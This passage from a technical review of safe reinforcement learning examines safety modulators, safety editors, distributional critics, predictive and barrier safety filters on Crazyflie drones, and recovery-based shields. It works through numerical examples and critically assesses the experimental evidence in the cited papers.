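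SMAC updates the weight λ with the Lagrangian method's rule, using each episode's discounted cost. With the experiment's budget of 50 and learning rate of 0.0001, an episode with a discounted cost of 80 raises λ by 0.003. A higher λ only makes the modulator's corrections larger, whereas in an ordinary Lagrangian agent it changes the objective of the agent's single policy.

The modulator's correction Δ is −λk, where k is the slope of the safety critic with respect to the action. For example, if the predicted cost rises by 0.4 for each unit of action and λ is 0.5, the modulator maximises −½Δ² − 0.5 × 0.4 × Δ, which gives Δ = −0.2. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues has a correction of the same form, but it recalculates λ at every step and sets it to zero when the proposal is safe. The modulator uses one λ for all states, so it corrects some safe proposals and may correct unsafe ones too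 little. But its safety critic predicts cost over many steps, so the modulator can respond to danger that a one-step prediction would miss.

The task policy can learn to undo such a correction. Suppose reward is highest at an action of 0.8 and the modulator subtracts 0.2, so a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.6. Because the task policy learns from the value of the executed action, it learns to propose 1, and the drone executes 0.8. If the cost is then over budget, λ rises and the corrections grow until the proposal reaches the end of the action range and the task policy can no longer compensate. This problem does not arise when the most rewarding action is also safe.

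The modulator also provides no protection at the start of training, because it has not yet learned what is dangerous. As it learns, its corrections change, so the convergence guarantee for shields with fixed corrections does not apply.

### The safety editor

Most of this design comes from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022). The paper's safety editor also adds a learned correction to the action proposed by a reward-maximising policy, but it doubles the correction before clipping. If actions and corrections both range from −1 to 1, doubling lets the editor change a proposed action of 1 to −1. Without doubling, it could only lower the action to 0.

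The editor also measures the size of a change differently. Instead of the distance between two actions, it uses the loss in Q-value:

d = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, ã)).

If the proposed action has a Q-value of 6 and the edited action 5, the loss is 1. If the edited action has a Q-value of 7, the loss is zero, however much it differs from the proposal. The task policy therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its proposals, because a proposal with a lower Q-value only gives the editor more freedom to reduce cost.

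Yu and colleagues tested the editor on 12 navigation tasks, in which robots moved among obstacles to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and on two car-racing tasks. They allowed an average of one violation per 2,000 steps. To score each method, they divided its reward by that of unconstrained SAC, then multiplied the result by the ratio of the permitted violation rate to the actual one, with that ratio capped at 1. An agent that earns 80 per cent of SAC's reward and violates the constraint twice as often as permitted scores 0.4.

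The safety editor scored an average of 1.10 over all 14 tasks. A Lagrangian version of SAC scored 0.67, using a policy network twice the usual size to match the editor's two networks. Unconstrained SAC scored 0.03 because it violated the constraint so often. On some navigation tasks, the editor had up to 200 times fewer violations than SAC at a similar success rate.

Yu and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to exploration. In one navigation task, they plotted the agents' routes at different stages of training. The Lagrangian agent soon learned to avoid obstacles but then stayed in a small area and took longer to find the goal. The editor redirected unsafe actions, so its agent kept exploring the gaps between obstacles.

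The editor earned more than unconstrained SAC in the racing task where the car had to stay on the track. SAC had no penalty for leaving the track, and its car often got lost. In the task where the car had to avoid obstacles on the track, SAC earned much more than the editor but far exceeded the budget. Safety clearly reduced reward only in this second task.

Replacing the Q-value loss with squared distance made little difference in navigation but greatly reduced reward in racing, and with obstacles on the track the agent hardly improved. Yu and colleagues explain that two similar actions can have very different values. SMAC uses squared distance, so it may have the same weakness on tasks like these. In another variant, the editor replaced the proposal instead of adding to it, and reward in navigation was clearly lower. Most proposals there are already safe, and an additive editor can leave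 them nearly unchanged by outputting values near zero.

### Modulating the reward instead of the action

The term "safety modulation" also describes a method that never changes an action. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight that depends on E, the cost so far in the episode plus the future cost predicted by a safety critic. With their settings, the weight is almost exactly

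f = 1 − 3^(E − 25),

where 25 is the budget. The weight is close to 1 for most of the range. It falls to 0.67 at an expected cost of 24, to 0 at 25 and to −2 at 26, so a reward of 1 becomes −2 when the agent expects to exceed the budget by one.

This method only works if rewards are positive. At an expected cost of 26, a reward of −1 would become +2, and the agent would benefit from exceeding its budget. The hovering drone's reward is negative unless the drone is very close to its target, so the method would need a different reward for this task.

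On six navigation tasks with three training runs each, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than a Lagrangian version of PPO. Plain PPO and constrained policy optimisation sometimes earned more reward but far exceeded the limit. Zhang and Guo also found that a looser limit early in training helped. They lowered the limit from 50 to 25 over 50 rounds of training. On a harder task, agents with a fixed limit of 25 earned much less reward. Nothing checks the policy's actions after training, so the method is not a shield.

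### Where overestimation comes from

SMAC's other component addresses errors in the critic. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is correct on average. But an agent that picks the higher estimate gets +1 unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected maximum is therefore

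¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5,

although the true maximum is 0. With ten actions it would be 0.998, since at least one estimate is almost certain to be too high. With continuous actions, the actor has a similar effect because it moves towards whatever the critic overrates.

The error then spreads through the learning targets. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the previous step is 0.495 too high. If every state has fresh errors of this size, the bias b in the Q-values settles where b = 0.99(b + 0.5), which gives 49.5, or 99 times the error at each step.

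The usual remedy, used in both TD3 and SAC, is to train two critics and take the lower estimate. In the two-action example, the lower of two independent estimates is −1 three quarters of the time, so the expected maximum over both actions is −0.125, a slight underestimate. Underestimates tend to do less harm than overestimates because the agent avoids actions that look poor, and the values of those actions spread less to other estimates.

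### A critic that predicts a distribution

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, proposed a different remedy, which SMAC adopts. A distributional critic predicts the whole range of returns that may follow an action. Theirs outputs a normal distribution with mean Q and standard deviation σ, and training moves it towards the distribution of the target. For a target with mean y, and ignoring how a network shares weights between states, the mean changes by

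Q ← Q + η(y − Q)/σ².

An ordinary critic follows the same rule without dividing by σ². If the target is too high by 0.495 and η is 0.1, one update adds a bias of 0.0495 to an ordinary critic and 0.0124 to a critic with σ = 2. Because σ grows with the noise in returns, the division reduces bias most where returns are noisy, which is also where overestimation tends to be worst. Duan and colleagues keep σ at 1 or above so that the division never increases the bias.

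Qi and colleagues present this result as a theoretical guarantee that their critic mitigates overestimation. But the formula divides the whole learning step by σ², including the part that corrects errors. Suppose the true value is 0 and the target stays at 0.5 throughout training:

| Updates | Estimate with σ = 1 | Estimate with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

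The higher variance delays the bias but does not reduce its final size. An ordinary critic with a quarter of the learning rate would give the same figures. The derivation therefore does not prove that the final bias falls, although it may fall for other reasons. Smaller steps average out more of the noise that causes overestimation, and training may stop before the bias fully builds up. In a network that shares weights between states, dividing by the variance also gives noisy states less influence.

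In experiments on simulated walking and running robots, Duan and colleagues measured a lower bias. They compared their critic with an ordinary single critic and with standard SAC, which takes the lower of two critics' estimates. They report the bias relative to the true value.

| Robot | Single critic | Single distributional critic | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | +15.9% | +5.3% | −10.2% |
| Ant | +9.2% | +3.5% | −4.1% |
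| Walker | +943.8% | +17.7% | −1.5% |
| Half-cheetah | +1.6% | −0.3% | −1.0% |

The distributional critic reduced overestimation without a second network, and the humanoid's return was 20 per cent higher than with SAC. Three years later, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) retested the original version on 12 tasks in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, with less favourable results. The original version had a larger bias than SAC in nine tasks and earned slightly less on the humanoid. It overestimated the true values of the humanoid's actions by 207 on average, while SAC underestimated them by 82.

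The refined version takes the lower of two distributional critics, which reduced the bias on the humanoid task to an underestimate of 42. It also multiplies the gradient by the average variance, because dividing by σ² had made learning sensitive to the scale of the rewards. This scaling restores the average step size, so slower learning cannot be the main reason for the low bias. *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for humanoid control, keeps the paired critics and the scaling.

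Other recent methods use the variance to change the target itself, which can reduce the final bias. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) makes its estimates more pessimistic when the variance is high. In the example above, lowering the target by 0.5 would remove the bias. *ADDQ* (2025) uses the variance to set the balance between ordinary Q-learning and a more cautious estimate for each state and action.

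SMAC takes the lower of two distributional critics but does not multiply by the average variance. It uses distributional critics for reward and ordinary critics for cost.

### Results in simulation and in flight

The drone was a Crazyflie 2.1, a 28-gram quadrotor that had to hover 1.5 metres above the ground. The agent observed its distance from the target, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. It set the upward acceleration and the desired roll (sideways tilt), pitch (forward or backward tilt) and yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). The reward fell as distance, speed and the size of the action increased, and included a bonus for staying very close to the target. The constraint limited the three angles, and each could add 1 to the cost at every step.

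Qi and colleagues trained SMAC, SAC and a Lagrangian version of SAC five times each, for 5 million steps, with a budget of 50 per episode. SAC learned to hover but exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian version failed to learn, and its Q-value estimates diverged. SMAC met the budget and achieved a higher return than SAC. SAC's Q-value estimates were too high, and SMAC's were closer to the true values.

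They then flew the SAC and SMAC policies on the real drone while a motion-capture system tracked its position and angles. The table shows the average number of violations over five rounds and the variation between rounds.

| Agent | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 72.80 ± 8.87 | 74.40 ± 5.41 | 95.00 ± 4.18 | 242.20 ± 10.73 |
| SMAC | 20.40 ± 2.70 | 20.20 ± 1.79 | 7.20 ± 2.59 | 47.80 ± 4.44 |

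SMAC had 80 per cent fewer violations, a difference far too large to be due to variation between rounds. Almost half of the reduction came from yaw. A hovering drone can stay in place whichever way it faces, so limiting yaw should reduce its reward little, if at all.

As in the hovering benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, safety and reward largely agree in this task, since a drone hovers best when it is nearly level and the reward already discourages large angle commands. SAC's lower return therefore reflects a failure to learn, and the experiment cannot show how much a modulator would reduce reward if the two conflicted.

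### How far the drone results support the method

The evidence that SMAC meets its budget on the real drone is weaker than the evidence that it reduces violations. Its mean of 47.80 is 2.20 below the limit of 50, a margin about half the size of the variation between rounds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from about 42 to 53. Individual flights could easily exceed the limit even if the average does not.

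It is also unclear which component produced the improvement. SMAC differs from both baselines in having a modulator and a distributional critic, and no experiment tests one without the other. The safety editor would have been an informative baseline because it pairs a very similar modulator with an ordinary critic, but Qi and colleagues cite it without comparing SMAC to it.

They attribute the Lagrangian agent's failure to the difficulty of balancing reward and cost in a single policy. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a Lagrangian version of SAC learned well enough to score 0.67 under a strict budget. The failure on the drone may therefore be due to the agent's settings or to something specific to the task.

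The distributional critic may not explain SMAC's more accurate Q-values, because the rewards are so small. The simulation multiplies each reward by 1/240, so a drone that hovered perfectly would earn at most 0.00625 per step, or 0.625 in total after discounting. Returns this small probably vary by much less than 1, but SMAC keeps σ at or above a minimum of at least 1. If the minimum was 1, σ probably stayed there for much of training, and dividing by the variance had no effect. A higher minimum would have acted mainly as a lower learning rate. The more accurate Q-values may have had another cause, such as the modulator keeping the drone in a narrower range of states.

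Two of the printed formulas also do not fit the experiment. The cost formula assigns a cost of 1 for each angle smaller than 0.2, so a level drone would incur the maximum cost of 3 at every step. The inequality is apparently reversed, since the stated aim is to limit the angles and SMAC's flights had smaller ones. The rule for λ compares the budget with discounted cost, whereas the flight results count every violation equally. If SAC's 242 violations were spread evenly over 1,000 steps, their discounted cost would be about 24, well within the budget. The code probably used undiscounted counts, but anyone reproducing the experiment would have to check both formulas.

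SMAC appears to have been published only as a preprint. Three members of the team, Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), also developed a model-based alternative, a barrier-function filter for drones, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*. The closest follow-up to SMAC is *A Safety-Adjusted Policy Optimization Algorithm and Application for Obstacle Avoidance* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Like SMAC, it uses one policy for reward and another to adjust the first policy's actions for safety, but it learns on-policy and uses measures other than squared distance for how much the adjustment changes an action. Xia and colleagues report better results than existing safe-learning methods and a test on a real device. Their task, flying a quadcopter past obstacles, is also a better test than hovering of how much safety reduces reward, because the shortest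 route may be unsafe.

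## A predictive safety filter on a drone flying a figure of eight

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a drone follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so reward and safety conflicted. A predictive safety filter corrected the drone's actions. Wabersich and Zeilinger designed this type of filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) so that any unmodified reinforcement learning algorithm could control a constrained system. Unlike SMAC's modulator, the filter needs a model of the drone to plan ahead.

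### Planning a way out at every step

At each control step, the filter receives the drone's state and the proposed action a. It then searches for a sequence of H actions, starting with a₀, that

minimises ‖a₀ − a‖²

under three conditions. Every state along the way must satisfy the limits, every action must be within the permitted range, and the final state must lie in a terminal set, a small invariant set with its own simple controller. The filter executes a₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again at the next step.

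Because no model is exact, the filter also needs a bound on the difference between the predicted and the real next state. It uses this bound to calculate all the states the drone could be in at each step of the plan, and all of them must satisfy the limits.

Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 2 metres per step. At each step it can change its speed by up to 1, and then it moves by its new speed. The policy always proposes +1. The filter plans four actions, and the terminal set contains every state in which the vehicle is stationary and has not passed the wall. The proposed action would raise the speed to 3, and even with full braking from then on, the vehicle would need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop. A speed of 2.67 is just low enough, since 2.67 + 1.67 + 0.67 ≈ 5, so the filter executes +0.67.

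If the filter planned only three actions, the vehicle would have to stand still one step earlier. Its next speed could then be at most 2, and the filter would execute 0. A shorter horizon therefore makes this filter stricter, because the terminal set requires the vehicle to reach safety before the horizon ends. It made the probabilistic shields of Brorholt and colleagues more permissive, because those shields did not account for danger beyond the horizon.

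Once the filter has found a plan, it can find one at every later step. After the drone executes the first action, the filter can reuse the remaining ones and append an action from the terminal controller, which keeps the system in the terminal set. This is guaranteed only if the model error never exceeds its bound.

### Chattering and stalling

In the example, the first correction is 0.33, but the vehicle must then brake fully. The policy still proposes +1, so the next correction is 2. Because the filter minimises only the current correction, it lets the vehicle approach the wall fast and then intervenes abruptly.

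On a real system, this can lead to chattering, in which the policy repeatedly steers towards a limit and the filter pushes the system back. The oscillation reduces performance and can also cause violations, because the model may be less accurate when the input changes this rapidly.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, proposed minimising the corrections over the next M steps. The filter does this by simulating the actions the policy would output in future states. With M = 2, the filter in the example would execute 0 now and plan another 0 for the next step. The two squared corrections total 2, compared with 0.11 + 4 = 4.11 for the original plan.

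The test used a Crazyflie 2.0 with a conventional controller that tried to fly past a position limit. With a filtering horizon of M = 10, the oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The total size of the corrections fell by 31 per cent, but their number rose from 76 to 194 out of 497 steps, because the filter intervened earlier and more gently. More interventions can therefore accompany better behaviour. In simulation, the longer horizon increased computing time by about 60 per cent.

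A predictive filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with four possible parking spaces and a trained policy for each. When a wall blocked the preferred route, a filter that followed only that route stopped the car near the wall. The car had no collisions in 50 episodes but never reached a parking space. With a filter that considered all four routes together and planned two seconds ahead, the car reached a space in all 50 episodes, and average return rose from 213 to 366.

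Jun and Joa also prove a bound on the return that filtering can cost:

loss ≤ √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest advantage of any action under the original policy, and δ limits how much filtering may change the policy's action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative here. Their filter also lacks a terminal set, and they do not guarantee that it will always find another plan.

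### Three changes to training

A policy trained without a filter has no reason to avoid proposals that the filter will later correct. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore made three changes to PPO's training:

- The filter corrects actions during training as well as in use. PPO stores the proposed action, as an on-policy algorithm must.
- The reward falls by α‖a − ã‖², a correction penalty with weight α.
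- Episodes start only from states in which the filter can find a plan. The program draws a random state, asks the filter to solve its problem there, and draws again if it has no solution.

The last change matters because a state within all the limits is not always feasible.

In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly the figure of eight, with 50 actions per second. The filter planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead, and its position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the figure itself. The reward per step was exp(−2d²), where d is the drone's distance in metres from the moving reference point, so a perfect flight would score 250. The reward is still 0.98 at a distance of 10 centimetres, so the tighter position limits alone should lower the total reward only slightly.

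They trained each kind of agent five times and tested them all from the same 100 starting states. Ordinary agents trained without the three changes, and some of them received a fixed penalty for each step that violated a limit. The returns below exclude all penalties.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with violations | Time per training step |
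|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Ordinary | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filtered | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filtered | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filtered | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

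Adding the filter to the ordinary agent without penalties reduced its return by 21.9, from 222.1 to 200.2. Training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 recovered 13.9 of those points. Both agents used the same filter during testing, so the recovered points had been lost in learning (J_shield − J_learned). The other 8 points could come from the constraint, the filter's caution or imperfect learning. An unfiltered agent can earn some of its reward by breaking the limits.

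A simple violation penalty with a weight of 0.1 raised the ordinary agent's filtered return to 210.3, which is 3.8 points, or less than 2 per cent, below the best result. The standard deviations were about 14 for both agents. They combine differences between starting states with differences between training runs, so they do not show whether the gap is real.

The difference in training violations is much clearer. Unfiltered agents spent most of their training outside the limits, partly because episodes continued after a violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had tried ending episodes at the first violation, but the unfiltered agents then failed to converge.

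The starting states also gave the filtered agents an advantage. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared in fair comparisons. A common flaw was changing the starting states only for the safe agents. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce this problem by testing all agents from the same states and trying every combination of the three changes. Safe starting states considerably improved learning speed and final return, but combining all three changes gave the highest return.

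A filtered training step took about five times as long as an ordinary one, but agents with filtering and safe starts needed 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200. Reaching that return therefore took them roughly twice the computing time. Saving steps would matter more on a physical drone, because each step takes flight time.

A predictive filter also sped up learning and raised average reward for a drifting vehicle in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025). Early in training, tracking errors built up and ended the episode despite the filter's large corrections. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths and needed fewer corrections.

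### What happens without the filter

When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from the agent with the highest filtered return, its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. Removing the filter from the agent trained with a penalty weight of 100 made almost no difference.

The size of the penalty explains this pattern. With a weight of 1, a correction of size 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.01 per step, out of a maximum of 1, so the agent can rely on the filter and lose little reward. With a weight of 100, the same correction reduces the reward by 1, which cancels the maximum reward for the step.

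This independence came with a lower reward. With the filter on, the agent with weight 100 earned 11.7 points less than the agent with weight 1. Like the punishments in the grid worlds, the penalty should not change which policy is best. But PPO explores by adding random variation to its actions, and near a limit some of these variations trigger corrections. With a high weight, the agent therefore probably learned to stay further from the limits than necessary.

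A weight of 10 gave the same average return, 210.7, with and without the filter. But removing the filter increased the standard deviation from 14.0 to 50.0, so some flights must have gone much worse. Whatever weight they were trained with, agents also violated the limits when they flew without the filter, so return alone does not show whether an agent can safely do without it.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with and without several kinds of shield and concluded that an agent trained with a shield always risks becoming dependent on it. They also found that PPO benefited more from shielded training than SAC did.

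*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* found even stronger dependence on the filter in teams of three simulated robots. SAC agents trained with a filter collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes once the filter was removed, although every robot reached its goal. One reason is that the filter prevents near-collisions during training, so the agents never learn how to respond to them. The paper proposes generating near-collisions artificially and training the policy to imitate the filter's response. This eliminated collisions in the same test, both for SAC and for a method that learns only from executed actions. The resulting policies flew up to five real Crazyflies without a filter, and 17 of 18 flights succeeded. But with 16 simulated robots, the main version of the method collided in 7 per cent of episodes.

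In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier filter during training and also reward the policy for proposing actions that satisfy the barrier condition. They report that the trained policies can run without the filter. In the tests with three robots, policies trained this way still collided in up to 67 per cent of episodes, so success on one robot may not carry over to a crowded space.

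### Five flights per agent

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained agents in a more detailed simulator and flew them on a Crazyflie 2.0 with the filter on. The drone had to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, and a perfect flight would earn a reward of 375. The table gives averages over five flights. The last column measures how abruptly the executed actions changed, so lower values mean smoother control.

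| Training | Penalty weight | Return | Training steps with violations | Rate of change of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 47.7% | 237.3 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 14.3% | 143.8 |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 11.9% | 234.8 |
| Filtered | 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 6.3% | 199.9 |
| Filtered | 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 2.7% | 154.0 |

The best filtered agent earned 52.6 points more than the plain baseline, but adding only the violation penalty to the baseline gained 48.2 points. The remaining difference of 4.4 points, or 1.4 per cent, could be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 10. The baseline with the violation penalty also flew more smoothly.

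The choice of baselines makes the small advantage even less convincing. In simulation, a violation penalty of 0.1 had worked better than a penalty of 1, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not fly an agent trained with the 0.1 penalty. They flew filtered agents with three different weights, which gave filtered training more chances to produce a high result.

They report that filtered training raised return by up to 20 per cent over the plain baseline and made control up to 35 per cent smoother, but these two figures come from different agents. The agent with weight 1 gained 20 per cent in return and 16 per cent in smoothness, while the agent with weight 10 gained 16 per cent in return and 35 per cent in smoothness.

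Filtering took only about 14 per cent more time per training step here, because the detailed simulator was already slow.

### Softened limits and a lower error bound

In theory, the filter should have prevented every violation during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the limits on the drone's state, however, so that the filter could always find a solution. In a softened problem, a limit x ≤ x_max becomes

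x ≤ x_max + s, with s ≥ 0,

and the filter pays a cost that grows with s. It can then choose a plan with a small violation when it finds no plan without one. This made the real flights possible and improved the simulation results, but the guarantee for hard limits no longer applies. In simulation, softening led to violations in 0.22 per cent of training steps, though none in the final tests with the filter.

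*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) develops a softened problem whose solution is guaranteed to steer the system back if it leaves the region where the original filter can find a plan. The method tightens the constraints and adds a barrier function at the end of the plan. The drone's filter only penalized violations, without this recovery guarantee.

For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also set the filter's bound on model error below the largest error they observed. The largest error was 0.1267, but the measurements contained many outliers, so they used the mean plus three standard deviations, 0.0515. The safety proof depends on this bound, and the largest observed error was about 2.5 times as large.

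If the errors followed a normal distribution, they would exceed this bound about once in 740 steps, or once every two flights. If we assume nothing about the distribution, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at most 10 per cent of errors exceed it. The outliers suggest that errors exceeded the bound more often than a normal distribution would predict.

A bound of 0.1267 would have made the set of possible future states grow faster. The filter would then have been more cautious and might often have found no plan. The lower bound therefore probably preserved some reward but weakened the guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not report how often the drone broke its limits in the real flights.

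### Adding a barrier filter during or after training

Qi and colleagues also had a Crazyflie fly a figure of eight, but their filter used a control barrier function instead of a planned trajectory. Three small spheres stood in or near the drone's path. For a stationary obstacle, the barrier function is

b = √(2δ(d − D)) − v,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, D the required safety distance, v the speed of approach and δ the strongest possible braking. The square root is the highest speed from which the drone can still stop in time. With 0.4 metres to spare and braking of 5 metres per second squared, it is 2 metres per second. The filter merges the functions for all obstacles into one and adds a fixed term to the action to counter disturbances such as wind. With this term, the proof guarantees that the drone stays in a slightly enlarged safe set, whose size depends on the strength of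 the disturbance.

Some PPO and SAC agents learned the figure of eight without obstacles and received the filter afterwards, while others trained with both the obstacles and the filter. Both approaches worked in simulation and on the real drone, even with a fan blowing at it. Agents trained with the filter had no collisions during training and followed the figure more closely in the final test. Adding the filter afterwards made training shorter and more likely to converge.

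This filter probably did less harm when added late because it had little to correct. Away from the three obstacles, the drone's tracking error was close to zero. The predictive filter, by contrast, enforced limits on speed, tilt and rotation throughout the flight, so the actions of an agent trained without it could conflict with those limits at any point.

The evidence for collision-free flight is incomplete. In 20 simulated tests, a Lagrangian version of PPO collided about twice on average without disturbances and seven times with them. Qi and colleagues report zero collisions for their filter after excluding outliers, which are the cases that matter most in a safety test. For the real flights, they show trajectories but give no success rate.

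Their safety theorem also assumes that the filter's optimisation problem always has a solution within the drone's acceleration limits, which is not guaranteed. A drone moving at 3 metres per second with 0.4 metres to spare would need to brake at 11.25 metres per second squared, more than twice the limit of 5. The barrier function is meant to keep the drone out of such states, but obstacles on several sides or a strong disturbance can still require more acceleration than the motors can deliver. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) confirms that tight limits can leave a barrier filter without a solution. In its simulations, the drone's smallest clearance was at most 1 millimetre, which leaves almost no room for sensor errors or delays.

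Adding a filter after training can also increase performance, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, found with a drone that flew through dense obstacles using a depth camera. They trained it with PPO and a reward for satisfying a barrier condition, then added a barrier filter only for use. In simulation, the filter raised the success rate at every speed:

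| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

In the figure-of-eight simulation, an agent could break a limit and keep earning reward, so the late filter reduced its return. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a collision meant failure, so preventing one usually helped the drone complete its task. Their filter changed 13 per cent of actions in the complex tests and reduced average speed from 4.99 to 4.90 metres per second when the target was 5 metres per second.

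More than half the flights at 9 metres per second failed even with the filter. Zhang and colleagues think the remaining failures at 3 metres per second were more often due to the drone getting stuck than to collisions. The policy's commands are weaker at low speed, so a correction of the same size can cancel most of the drone's forward motion.

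## Shields that rely on a backup controller, and how they lose reward

The predictive filter on the drone searches for a new escape plan at every control step. A recovery-based shield avoids this search by checking only one manoeuvre, such as full braking, which a simple backup controller can carry out. Osbert Bastani proposed one such shield, model predictive shielding (MPS), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019). MPS predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if that state is recoverable, meaning the backup controller could bring the system from there into a known invariant set without violating a constraint on the way. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action.

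As with the predictive filter, if a safe fallback exists at one step, one will also exist at the next, as long as the model is accurate. Engineers therefore need to verify only the backup controller, not the neural network.

### Why a weak backup costs reward

For a driving robot, a state is recoverable if the robot can brake safely to a stop, as Li and Bastani explain in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019). A car with speed v and constant deceleration b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but 25 metres if it brakes at 2.

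Suppose the brakes can deliver 5, but the backup controller uses only 2. The shield then limits the car's speed as if the brakes were that weak. At a distance d from a wall, the highest recoverable speed is √(2bd):

| Distance to wall | Highest speed, braking at 5 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20.0 m/s | 12.6 m/s |
| 10 m | 10.0 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 5.0 m/s | 3.2 m/s |

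The weak backup lowers the permitted speed by 37 per cent at every distance. Any reward the car loses as a result comes from the shield's strictness (J_con − J_shield), because avoiding the wall does not require such low speeds.

Now suppose the car is 25 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and its policy is about to turn into a clear side road 10 metres ahead. If the backup brakes in a straight line at 2 metres per second squared, MPS has to start braking now, even though the policy's route is safe, because after one more step at this speed the backup could no longer stop the car before the wall. Kim and colleagues compare MPS with a shield called gatekeeper, which simulates the task policy for longer and looks for a later moment at which the backup would work. The road is clear after the turn, so gatekeeper lets the car continue. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy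 in control in every state where MPS does, and it may do so in others. However, it has to predict the policy's behaviour further ahead.

### When the backup ignores the task

A backup controller also costs reward once it takes over. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this loss recovery regret. In a state s where the shield intervenes, it is

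V*(s) − Q*(s, backup action),

the difference between the best possible return from s and the best return still possible after one backup action. If a robot could earn 10 by driving around an obstacle but at most 9 after braking for one step, the regret is 1.

Banerjee and colleagues' shield, DMPS, still uses the backup controller to test whether states are recoverable, but usually replaces its action with a planned one. The planner looks five steps ahead, considers only recoverable states, and maximises the reward over those steps plus the critic's estimate of later reward. They prove that with unlimited search, the regret is at most proportional to γⁿ for a plan of n steps. With γ = 0.99 and five steps, this factor is still about 0.95, so the theorem does little to explain the results.

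The paper reports that in eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, MPS intervened about 90 times per episode and DMPS about 21 times. In one version of the hardest task, the agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. With MPS it earned a reward of −0.9 and needed 240 interventions per episode, while with DMPS it earned 13.0 and needed 24. The MPS backup controller kept pushing the agent back from the first opening, so the agent rarely experienced what lay beyond it. Much of the lost reward therefore probably came from the agent failing to learn. DMPS requires an exact, deterministic model of the environment, and planning took 0.4 seconds each time the shield intervened.

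### A shield with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces the exact model with one learned during training. The learned model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, which shrinks as data accumulate. The shield uses it to simulate the proposed action followed by a series of backup actions. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid that covers the likely outcomes. The shield allows the proposed action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

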